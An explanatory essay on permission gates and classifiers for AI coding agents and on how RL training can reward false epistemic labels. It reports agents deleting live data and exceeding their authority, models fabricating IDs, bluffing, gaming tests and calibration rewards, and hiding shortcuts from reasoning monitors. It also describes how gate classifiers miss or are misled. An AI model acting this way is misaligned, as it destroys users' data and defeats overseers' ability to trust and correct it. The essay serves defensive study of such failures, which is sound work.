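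The models committed 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when given two past prices, and 54.0% when given a full panel of market indicators. The average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points. Stated confidence would therefore have given a gate almost no information about this change. Answering "50%" every time would also have scored better than the models' predictions.

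Another experiment tested whether the numbers on the panel mattered. The models committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. Aggarwal then replaced every figure on the full panel with values from other dates, adjusted to be consistent with each other. The models still committed 36.8% of the time.

The models varied widely around these averages. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect, four models never committed in this experiment, and three nearly always did, whatever they saw. The 12 models were right 99.9% of the time on questions that the panels did answer, so ability does not explain the differences.

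Every figure on a panel would count as observed, since the model read it there, but the claim that the price will rise is at best correlational. A gate that allowed an action because many of the premises were observed would make the same mistake as the models. The gate has to check the label on the claim that the action depends on.

Aggarwal then told the models to classify each question before choosing what to do. With the full panel, they called the question unknowable 90% of the time. Across the full panel and the bare question, they committed in 4 of the 910 cases (0.4%) they had labeled unknowable. With the full panel, the instruction reduced the commitment rate from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to "be thorough and diligent" reduced it only to 47.6%, so the classification itself seems to have helped.

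This is good evidence for asking an agent to label a claim before it chooses an action. But the figures also imply that nearly all the remaining commitments came from the one question in ten that the models did not call unknowable. When an agent labels first, the main remaining danger is therefore that it chooses the wrong label. The models in this test also had nothing to gain from a false label, unlike an agent that needs a particular label to finish its task.

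Aggarwal also trained a small model (3 billion parameters) to decline such questions. The 540 training examples were mostly about things like dice, coins and timers. On the original 40 market questions, the model never committed to an answer, but it still answered the questions that the data could settle. The training also carried over to cryptocurrency prices, sports and weather.

When the response format allowed only a decision and a probability, without reasoning, the model often called for a web search instead of declining, although no search can reveal a future price. Its accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from at least 89% to between 46% and 78%, depending on the training run. In one run of a variant trained on 516 examples, the model committed to an answer on all 48 unknowable questions about cryptocurrency and weather, and gave a probability each time.

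The format may not be the only cause, because some of the questions also differed. But many tool calls are similarly rigid, with fields only for a command and its arguments. If a gate requires a label in such a call, the format should leave room for the agent to reason before it fills in the label.

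## Gates that judge the action and ignore the agent's account

A gate can also work without labels. Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reads nothing the agent has written about an action when deciding whether to allow it. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on several plans that August. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode unless configured otherwise.

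Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and, over time, stopped paying close attention. Auto mode gives the decision to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks each action.

Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch two kinds of error. In the first, which Anthropic calls "overeager" behavior, the agent goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. In the second, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test one. A month later, the PocketOS agent made both errors while running in another company's product.

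### The three tiers

Many actions never reach the classifier. The first tier allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and actions covered by the user's narrow rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier.

The second tier allows edits to files inside the project folder, since the user can review those through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, goes to the third tier, the classifier.

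The classifier first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If that answer is to block, it considers the same input again and reasons before deciding. The agent receives the reason for any block and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Software removes the agent's own text and the tool results, so the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. At PocketOS, such a classifier would have received the user's request and the command containing `volumeDelete`, but no statement from the agent that the deletion would affect only staging.

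The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. But a subagent receives its instructions from the main agent in place of a user's message, so every task it gets looks authorized. The classifier therefore also checks these instructions when the main agent sends them, while the user's original request is still available for comparison.

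### Why the agent's text is left out

Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a wrong decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action or that a target was definitely its own. Anthropic also removes tool results because they can contain hostile text from outside.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when given both the agent's text and the tool results. Given only the tool calls, it let fewer dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

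The first of these results supports leaving out the agent's account, but it doesn't show that tool results alone do harm, because Anthropic added both at once. Anthropic also gives no figures for the comparison.

### How often the classifier is right

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

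| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces unnecessary blocks from about 850 to 40, but more than doubles the share of overeager actions missed, to 17%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the missed actions do. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from about nine missed actions in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

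In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's history. So although this gate ignores the agent's claims, it still has to judge whether the user authorized the action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with people. In each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

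The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This evidence is correlational, and people using each mode may have been doing different kinds of work.

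### "Cancel my job"

In one of the incidents behind auto mode, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Anthropic says auto mode would block this because the user might have meant a different job, and the one the agent picked could belong to somebody else.

Accurate labels would mark "this job exists" as observed and "this is the user's job" as inferred from a similar name. A false label on the second claim would not affect auto mode's decision, because the classifier never receives the agent's labels.

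However, an agent might run one command to list jobs and another to cancel job abc123. The list might show that abc123 is the user's only job, or one of several with similar names. It might also not contain abc123, in which case the agent invented the ID. The classifier receives the same text in all three cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it made up, and accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against hostile text.

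Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured how missing tool results affect permission checks. They told nine models which jobs an agent was allowed to cancel, then had the models judge recorded cancellations. Without the tool results, the models approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations, because the command often contained only an ID. Adding the tool results reduced this to 4%, without the need for the agent's own account.

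A record-based label could give the classifier the missing fact without passing along the rest of the tool results. Software would search the log for abc123 and add a label stating, for example, that the job list had returned this ID two minutes earlier with "alex" as its owner.

This would partly reopen the channel that Anthropic closed. Anyone who can name a job could put a persuasive sentence in the name. The agent could also influence the label by running a command that prints "abc123", which would make the ID appear in a tool result. Software should therefore pass on only short fields in a fixed format, such as the ID and owner, and only from tools that look things up.

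Even an accurate label could mislead the classifier. In Anthropic's example, the ID of the wrong job came from a real query. A label recording this would be accurate but would not show that the job belonged to the user. The classifier already tends to mistake loosely related remarks for consent, and it might mistake this label for consent too. The job owner's name would be more useful than the source of the ID.

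### Facts that software can supply

Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the project's current git status, which lists uncommitted changes. Software supplies these facts, so the agent cannot misstate them.

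Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on an outside firm's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after a set of changes that included these facts. The changes also included new rules about handling data, so the facts may not account for all of the improvement.

Another rule covers deletions whose target the classifier can't identify. The classifier blocks a command that would forcibly delete a whole folder if the folder's name is in a variable whose value came only from an earlier tool result. Anthropic explains that the agent can then retry with the full path written out. This lets the classifier check the path against its other rules, but it still can't tell where the agent got the path.

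*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) describes CAPER, a system that runs an agent's command before a reviewing model decides whether to allow it. CAPER saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network switched off, and gives the model a short report of the effects. If the model blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot.

The same command can have different effects in different projects. `make clean && make` may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the instructions in each project's Makefile.

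Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
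| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Showing the model an action's predicted effects, which are inferred, prevented harm about as well as showing it the observed effects. But predictions left the model uncertain, so it still blocked most of the safe counterparts of harmful actions. Observed effects nearly eliminated these unnecessary blocks. When the model had observed effects, it also did slightly better without the dialogue, which fits Anthropic's view that extra text can distract a classifier. A gate does need the user's request when the same deletion would be right in one task and wrong in another.

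Of the dangerous tasks in this set, 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 6.9% when CAPER replaced auto mode's classifier. The test suits CAPER because all the harm was to local files. A trial run of the PocketOS command would have shown an attempt to contact Railway, but not what was on the volume.

### What the user has allowed

Independent tests with vague requests have produced much higher miss rates than Anthropic's own tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests that had a clear goal but left details such as the exact targets open. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the test permitted.

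Part of the problem was that the classifier never reviewed the second tier, edits to project files, which made up about 37% of the actions that changed something. When agents couldn't find the expected cleanup command, they often edited the underlying files instead. But the classifier also missed 70% of the forbidden actions it did review.

In November, Yang and colleagues ran the same requests on newer versions of three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The gates approved between 54% and 93% of forbidden actions. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that were in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old files without saying that other people's files were off limits. A careful person with the same information might also have approved many of these actions.

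The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had the gates judge the same actions again.

| Gate | Forbidden actions approved, before | After | Permitted actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the full tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The rules came from the test's answer key, so real users would probably state them less completely.

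Having the rules also determined whether extra facts helped the gate. A file's owner, for example, matters only if the gate has a rule about whose files the agent may delete. In the experiment with nine models, adding tool results left the overall miss rate at about 60% when the rules were missing, but reduced it from 9% to 2% when they were stated.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes Codex's gate, which takes the opposite approach to Anthropic's. The gate reviews actions that would go beyond the agent's sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. The reviewing model receives the agent's visible messages and tool results but not its hidden reasoning, and can make read-only checks of its own.

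*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. The paper also reports cases where auto-review could be misled into approving a command. Codex's gate missed more than Claude Code's in the November tests, but the two used different models and judged different agents' actions, so the results don't show whether reading the agent's messages caused the extra misses.

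### The case for and against ignoring claims

A gate that judges actions can stop a risky action even if the agent never considered the risk. It also gives the agent no reason to mislabel a claim, because it ignores the agent's account. Anthropic adds that such a gate complements monitoring of the agent's reasoning, since it can catch an action that breaks a rule even when the agent hides a bad motive.

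The drawback is that the gate doesn't consider whether the agent checked its claims. If two agents issue the same command, one that confirmed the job's owner gets the same decision as one that guessed. The gate must either block both or allow both.

The evidence supports ignoring the agent's account much more strongly than it supports ignoring the log. A gate can settle whether a job belongs to the user by checking the owner's name in a database, but it can put little trust in the agent's statement that the job is the user's. Auto mode already disregards some of the agent's judgments. According to Anthropic, if a user says not to deploy until a review is finished, the agent's own conclusion that the review is finished does not lift the restriction.

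Auto mode's current rules would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion. One of them blocks the agent from deleting a resource that holds data if the agent didn't create it in that session and the user didn't name it.

But if a developer at PocketOS had made the agent's mistake and typed an instruction to delete that exact volume, the classifier would have had clear consent and no sign that the volume held live data. To catch this mistake, software would have to check what the volume was attached to just before the deletion, as it now does with git status.

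## Training an agent without rewarding false labels

Unlike auto mode, a gate that reads labels lets an agent benefit from a false label. If developers train an agent behind such a gate and reward it for finishing tasks, the training can teach it to write "observed" on claims it never checked, even if nobody intends this.

### How training can teach mislabelling

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to produce text more like the high-scoring attempts. A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt each task several times and compares each score with the group's average.

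In a hypothetical training task like the PocketOS case, deleting a volume would clear a fault, but the volume also holds live data. The grader gives 1 if the fault is gone and 0 if it isn't. In ten of 16 attempts, the agent labels the scope claim "assumed". The gate holds the deletion for a lookup, which shows the live database, and the attempt ends with the fault still there. In the other six, the agent labels the claim "observed", perhaps through an ordinary labeling error, and the deletion goes ahead.

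The average score is 6/16, or 0.375. The six attempts with false labels scored 0.625 above the average and the ten honest ones scored 0.375 below it, so the update makes the word "observed" more likely the next time. This happens without any plan to deceive, because the first false labels arise by chance and the scoring then reinforces them.

If the volume had been disposable, all 16 attempts would have finished and scored the same, and the model would have learned nothing about labels. The incentive to mislabel therefore comes from the tasks where a check would have stopped the agent, which are the tasks the gate is for. A grader that detected the lost database would remove the incentive here, but graders only penalize damage that somebody thought to look for.

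*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a similar problem in training a model that retrieves medical evidence before answering questions. When training rewarded only correct answers, the rate of fabricated justifications rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. When the reward also depended on whether the evidence supported the justification, the rate fell to 4.7%, with no loss of accuracy. A label gate would reward a false label by letting the agent finish its task, whereas the first reward gave no extra credit for a fabricated justification.

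### How often to audit

Developers can counter this by auditing labels during training and penalizing the false ones. Suppose a finished task earns 1 and an unfinished one earns 0. An honest label leads to a check, which lets the agent finish 70% of the time. A false label lets the agent finish unless an audit catches it. Audits cover a share *a* of the labels, catch every false label they examine, and replace the reward with a penalty of −*F*. The average rewards are:

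- Honest label: 0.7
- False label: (1 − *a*) − *aF*, which equals 1 − *a*(1 + *F*)

An agent gets more reward on average from honest labels than from false ones when *a* > 0.3/(1 + *F*). If a caught agent only loses its reward (*F* = 0), developers have to audit more than 30% of labels. If it also loses twice the value of the task (*F* = 2), the threshold falls to 10%.

More generally, if the check lets the agent finish with probability *q*, the audit rate has to exceed (1 − *q*)/(1 + *F*).

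| Chance of finishing after an honest label | Break-even rate, *F* = 0 | *F* = 2 | *F* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 80% | 27% | 8% |
| 0% | 100% | 33% | 10% |

The 70% is an average over many tasks, and an agent can learn to mislabel only on tasks with signs that the lookup will fail, while labeling honestly on the rest. With *F* = 2, an audit rate of 12% would give honest labels a higher average reward than false ones, but it would not deter false labels on tasks where the lookup is bound to fail.

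Replacing frequent audits with large penalties can teach an agent to understate what it knows, because auditors sometimes reject honest labels. Suppose they wrongly reject 10% of the honest "observed" labels they check. At an audit rate of 12% and *F* = 2, an honest "observed" label then earns the agent 0.964 on average. If a lookup would confirm 98% of these claims, the agent can average 0.98 by labeling them "assumed" and repeating the lookup. It would learn to label observed claims as "assumed", and a larger penalty would strengthen that incentive.

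### Audits in real training runs

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested audits on a different kind of cheating. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems that it could pass by writing its own test function instead of solving the problem. A pass earned a reward of 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5. They could run the full tests on only about a third of the passes. At the start, 24% of attempts were cheats.

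Random audits failed to stop the cheating. In the last ten of 40 training steps, the share of cheats was between 36% and 56%, depending on the run and on whether the researchers audited single attempts or all the passes on a problem. This fits the formula above. The penalty was as large as the gain from passing, so *F* is 1, and with 33% of passes audited, honesty earns more reward on average than cheating only on problems that the model can solve more than 34% of the time.

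The researchers then kept the same budget rule but started with the problems on which the fewest attempts had passed. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs, with about half as many audits. When a cheat passes and most other attempts in its group fail, its reward is far above the group's average, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. Catching these cheats therefore has the most effect.

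The size of the penalty also mattered. When a caught cheat earned the same 0.5 as an honest failure, targeted audits did no better than audits of randomly chosen problems. If all the passes on a problem are cheats and the auditors catch every one, all the attempts score 0.5, and the model learns nothing from them. If a caught cheat scores −2.5 instead, it ranks below the honest failures, and training makes cheating less likely.

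In a second set of tasks, Li and colleagues audited only 28% of passes and raised the penalty for a caught cheat from −0.8 to −5.94 to compensate. This also reduced cheating, but the models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models trained with targeted audits. Rare, very large penalties make each update noisier. Many versions of GRPO also rescale the scores within each group, so increasing the penalty beyond a certain size has almost no extra effect.

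For labels, this suggests auditing "observed" first on tasks where most other attempts got stuck at the gate.

### When bluffing pays

Audits work only if someone can find out whether a label is false. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when a model is rewarded for an answer that nobody can confirm. In one task, a model has to say whether a short Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can check that input. Tests can't confirm "correct", because a function that passes them may still have faults.

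The model receives a reward of *b* for any "correct" verdict and *r* for a "buggy" verdict with an input that the checker accepts. On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff that always receives *b*. An honest attempt receives *pr* on average, where *p* is the share of the model's inputs that the checker accepts. In any group that contains both kinds of answer, training should therefore favor honesty if *pr*/*b* is above 1 and bluffing if it is below 1. One of the code models had a *p* of 0.735 before training. If *b* and *r* were equal, its ratio would also be 0.735, and it should learn to bluff.

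Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction with two code models, on four versions of a logic puzzle, and on school math problems where "I don't know" earned the guaranteed reward. In the puzzles, the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some rules. A run "collapsed" if by the end the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items, and "survived" if it did so on at least 60%. The table shows the nearest ratios at which every run collapsed or every run survived.

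| Task | *p* before training | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training on proofs | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training on proofs | 0.77 | No collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
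| School math | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and many figures in the table come from a single run, so the boundaries are approximate.

Some runs survived even though their ratio started slightly below 1, because the model improved during training. A checker rewards only valid attempts, and on the easier logic puzzles this raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough to push the ratio above 1. A control experiment tested this explanation by replacing the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same odds as at the start of training. In nine matched pairs of runs that began below 1, five of the runs with a checker survived, and all nine lottery runs collapsed.

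A run above 1 can still look bad at first. "Correct" is the right answer for half of the programs, and learning to say it about those makes the model say it about buggy ones too. The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*.

Here *p̃* is the success rate, weighted toward items on which the model still gives both verdicts, and *κ* is the extra push from items where the bluffing verdict is right. This push shrinks as the model settles on its answers to those items. At a ratio of 1.25, both code models' honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

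Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also caused errors. At a ratio of 2, the code models recognized about as many correct programs as they had before training. At a ratio of 3, the share they recognized fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. The models got better at detecting bugs, but they also reported bugs in about half of the programs that had none.

Collapsed models still distinguished true from false conclusions internally, at least on the easier logic puzzles, though they had stopped reporting the difference. Before training, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell whether a conclusion follows. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. It still ranked true and false conclusions correctly in 92% to 99% of pairs, although the scores had shifted so far that its original cutoff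 misclassified most of the false ones.

### What the threshold suggests for labels

Applying these results to labels is an inference, since none of the models used an agent's tools or labeled claims. Labeling a claim "observed" without checking it would correspond to the bluff, and looking something up and citing the result would correspond to the honest attempt. With a 70% success rate, equal rewards and no audits, the ratio is 0.7, so the agent would probably learn to mislabel.

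Audits lower the average reward for a false label. At the break-even audit rate of 10% with *F* = 2, that reward is 0.7 and the ratio is exactly 1, so the two calculations agree. Auditing 15% of labels raises the ratio to about 1.3, and auditing 20% raises it to 1.75. Developers should probably aim for a margin like this and not abandon a training run because honesty falls at first. They should also watch for the opposite error, in which an agent rewarded too much for admitting doubt starts labeling real observations "assumed".

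The order of training may matter too. On the harder logic puzzles, a model first rewarded only for valid proofs, or valid evidence that no proof existed, stayed at least 67% honest after it was switched to a harsher reward. A model trained on the harsher reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and recovered to at most 47%. By analogy, developers could begin with frequent audits and reduce them once the agent is good at finding evidence.

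An "observed" label is easier to verify than a verdict about code, because software can check the label against the log, whereas tests can't prove that a program is correct. If the gate rejects any such label without a valid pointer to a tool result, the agent gets no reward for bluffing without evidence. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence in the logic puzzles, the models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout. Bluffing remains a problem for judgments that software can't check, such as whether an inference is sound.

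### Gaming a reward for calibration

Developers might also reward the agent directly for describing its own certainty accurately. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin et al., 2026) shows how this can backfire. In its experiments, a model gives an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. One of the rewards tested is 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² for a correct answer and −2*c*² for a wrong one.

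If the model has a probability *p* of being right and states it honestly, its average reward is *p*(2*p* − 1). For a question it has a 30% chance of answering correctly, that is −0.12. The model can get a higher reward, almost 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence close to 0. Its stated confidence is then accurate, but its answer is useless. If both 2s in the reward are replaced by 1s, the honest average becomes *p*², which is never negative, so an honest attempt always scores at least as well on average as a deliberately wrong answer.

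The researchers found this behavior in practice. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions from documents, some of which they had removed. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the faulty reward lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Models trained on such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did almost no harm on one set of math problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

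A reward for accurate labels could have a similar loophole. An agent can get a perfect labeling score by making only trivial claims, such as how many files a folder contains, and giving up on tasks that need harder claims. The reward for finishing has to be large enough that an agent never gets more total reward by giving up.

Training can make a model's answers both more accurate and better supported by evidence. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models both for correct answers and for answers that the retrieved evidence supported. On heart diagnoses, the share supported by evidence rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and accuracy also improved.

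### Confessions

Another approach is to ask the model for an honest report that can't reduce its reward for the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a "confession" after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed them, and mentions any doubts. A separate judge scores the confession only on honesty and completeness, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

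In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. If it misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehavior. Most of the failures to confess seemed to come from confusion, for example when the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why a model that learns to trick the grader of its work shouldn't also learn to fool the judge of its confession. On a hard programming task, the model might have a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. Confessing is easy, because the model only has to point to the trick. Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, confessing earns more reward as long as the judge accepts an honest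 confession more than half the time.

An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at detecting the failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, and by the end the model reported nearly all of its failures.

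OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did not train confessions at large scale. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer developers' questions and still leave out a problem they didn't think to ask about. An agent that never considered whether a test database was separate from the live one might not mention this in its confession.

### Why a gate breaks the arrangement

Unlike a confession, which comes after the work and can no longer change the result, a label comes before the action and determines whether it runs. An agent that honestly labels a claim "assumed" may therefore fail to finish the task and lose the main reward, even if a separate judge rewards the label only for honesty.

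In the audit example, let *v* be the chance that the judge accepts an honest label, *h* the chance that it accepts a false one, and *w* the reward for an accepted label. With confessions, an honest label has a higher expected reward than a false one whenever *v* is greater than *h*. Behind a gate without audits, the expected reward is 0.7 + *wv* for an honest label and 1 + *wh* for a false one, so the honest label's is higher only if *w*(*v* − *h*) > 0.3. If *v* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.5, *w* has to be more than 75% of the reward for finishing the task.

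The most direct remedy is to no longer count a justified stop as a failure. If the lookup shows that a volume holds live data, and the agent cites the result and leaves the volume alone, the grader can give it full marks. The honest label then earns as much reward as an undetected false one, so even occasional audits make honesty the better choice. The grader should require a real lookup result, or the agent may learn to stop whenever a task looks hard.

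Developers could also leave the gate inactive during training, so that it records labels but doesn't block anything. The agent would then lose nothing by labeling its claims honestly. However, it would get no practice at recovering from a block, and any later training with the gate switched on would restore the incentive to label claims falsely.

If the task reward applied only to the agent's text outside the labels, it wouldn't directly reinforce false labels, but it would still reinforce the sentences that lead up to them, such as "I have confirmed that this volume belongs to staging". After a sentence like that, the model is likely to write "observed" anyway.

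Confessions could still help with audits. After a task, developers could ask the agent which of its labels were too strong and use the answers to estimate how common mislabelling is. If they also took away the task reward whenever the agent admitted to a false label, they would teach it not to confess.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A penalty can teach a model to stop mentioning a behavior without stopping the behavior. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

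During the run, signs of such shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, while words related to them became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of how many shortcuts the model took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

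In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although two runs are not much evidence.

The result agrees with OpenAI's earlier *CoT Monitoring*, which reported that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the reward can produce more capable and better-behaved agents when the training pressure is low. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi explains that under enough pressure, models learn to keep their intentions out of their reasoning. Developers also apply this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such incidents can make bad behavior look unintentional, and that later models could inherit the habit if developers train them on the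 affected reasoning.

### Penalizing labels that the log disproves

A label is also something the agent writes about its own work. Whether penalizing false labels carries the same risk depends on how the agent can avoid the penalty. In Google's run, the model could avoid it by leaving out a few words. If the penalty applies when a label contradicts the log, and the gate treats an unlabeled claim as assumed, leaving out the label won't help. The easiest way to avoid the penalty may then be to do the lookup or write the honest label.

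An agent could also cheat by printing fake evidence into the log or citing an irrelevant lookup, unless the gate accepts only output from lookup tools and matches IDs. Or it could change a label from "observed" to "inferred", which is harder for software to disprove, but it would gain nothing under the weakest-premise rule.

The penalty becomes much more dangerous if auditors use the agent's reasoning as evidence. If the agent is penalized for writing "I haven't checked this" and then labelling the claim "observed", it could avoid the penalty just by leaving out the admission, and developers would lose one of their best ways to detect mislabelling. During training, the program that penalizes labels should therefore read only the tool calls and their results. Developers can still read the reasoning to find problems and fix the tasks or the grader, as long as what they read never becomes part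 of the score.

Even this separation may not be complete, because the same model writes the reasoning and the labels. A model that learns to write more confident labels may also start to reason more confidently. Google's comparison run is mildly reassuring, but it didn't involve labels.

### What researchers have not yet tried

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained an agent with a gate that permits or blocks actions based on epistemic status labels. The closest experiments each lack part of this setup. *MedAgent-R1* and Tamo and colleagues rewarded models for staying close to the evidence, but the reward didn't determine which actions the models could take. Aggarwal trained a small model to decline unanswerable questions, but misclassifying them could not increase its reward. Bottman and Oblomkov studied the incentive to bluff, but without a gate.

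The missing experiment would train copies of one agent on the same tasks and count false labels throughout training. The gate would be active for some copies and only record labels for the others. The difference in false labels between the two groups would show how much mislabelling the gate causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and mislabelling could be one such trait.

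## Testing a gate before relying on it

Before a company lets a gate protect live data, it can run the agent and the gate together on test tasks and measure four things:

- Label accuracy: how often the log supports the label on a claim.
- Unsupported actions let through: of the attempted actions that lacked the support they needed, the share that the gate allowed.
- Supported actions blocked: of the attempted actions that had all the support they needed, the share that the gate stopped.
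- Delay: the time that checks, extra lookups and questions to the user add to a task.

A gate's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 20 of which are unsupported, and the gate allows 10 of those 20. The wrongly allowed actions make up only 1% of all attempts, but they are half of the unsupported actions the gate was meant to stop.

Delay is the easiest of the four to measure. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, comparing an agent's claims with signed records of its tool calls added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Independent checks, such as fetching a cited web page again, added 200 to 500 milliseconds. So most of a gate's delay will probably come from the agent's extra lookups and from waiting for people to answer.

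### Checking labels against the log

Testers can plant errors and count how many the checking software finds. The same paper used 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 with planted errors and 600 without. Its software detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. Testers know the right answer when they plant the errors themselves, but planted errors may be easier to detect than the mistakes agents make on their own.

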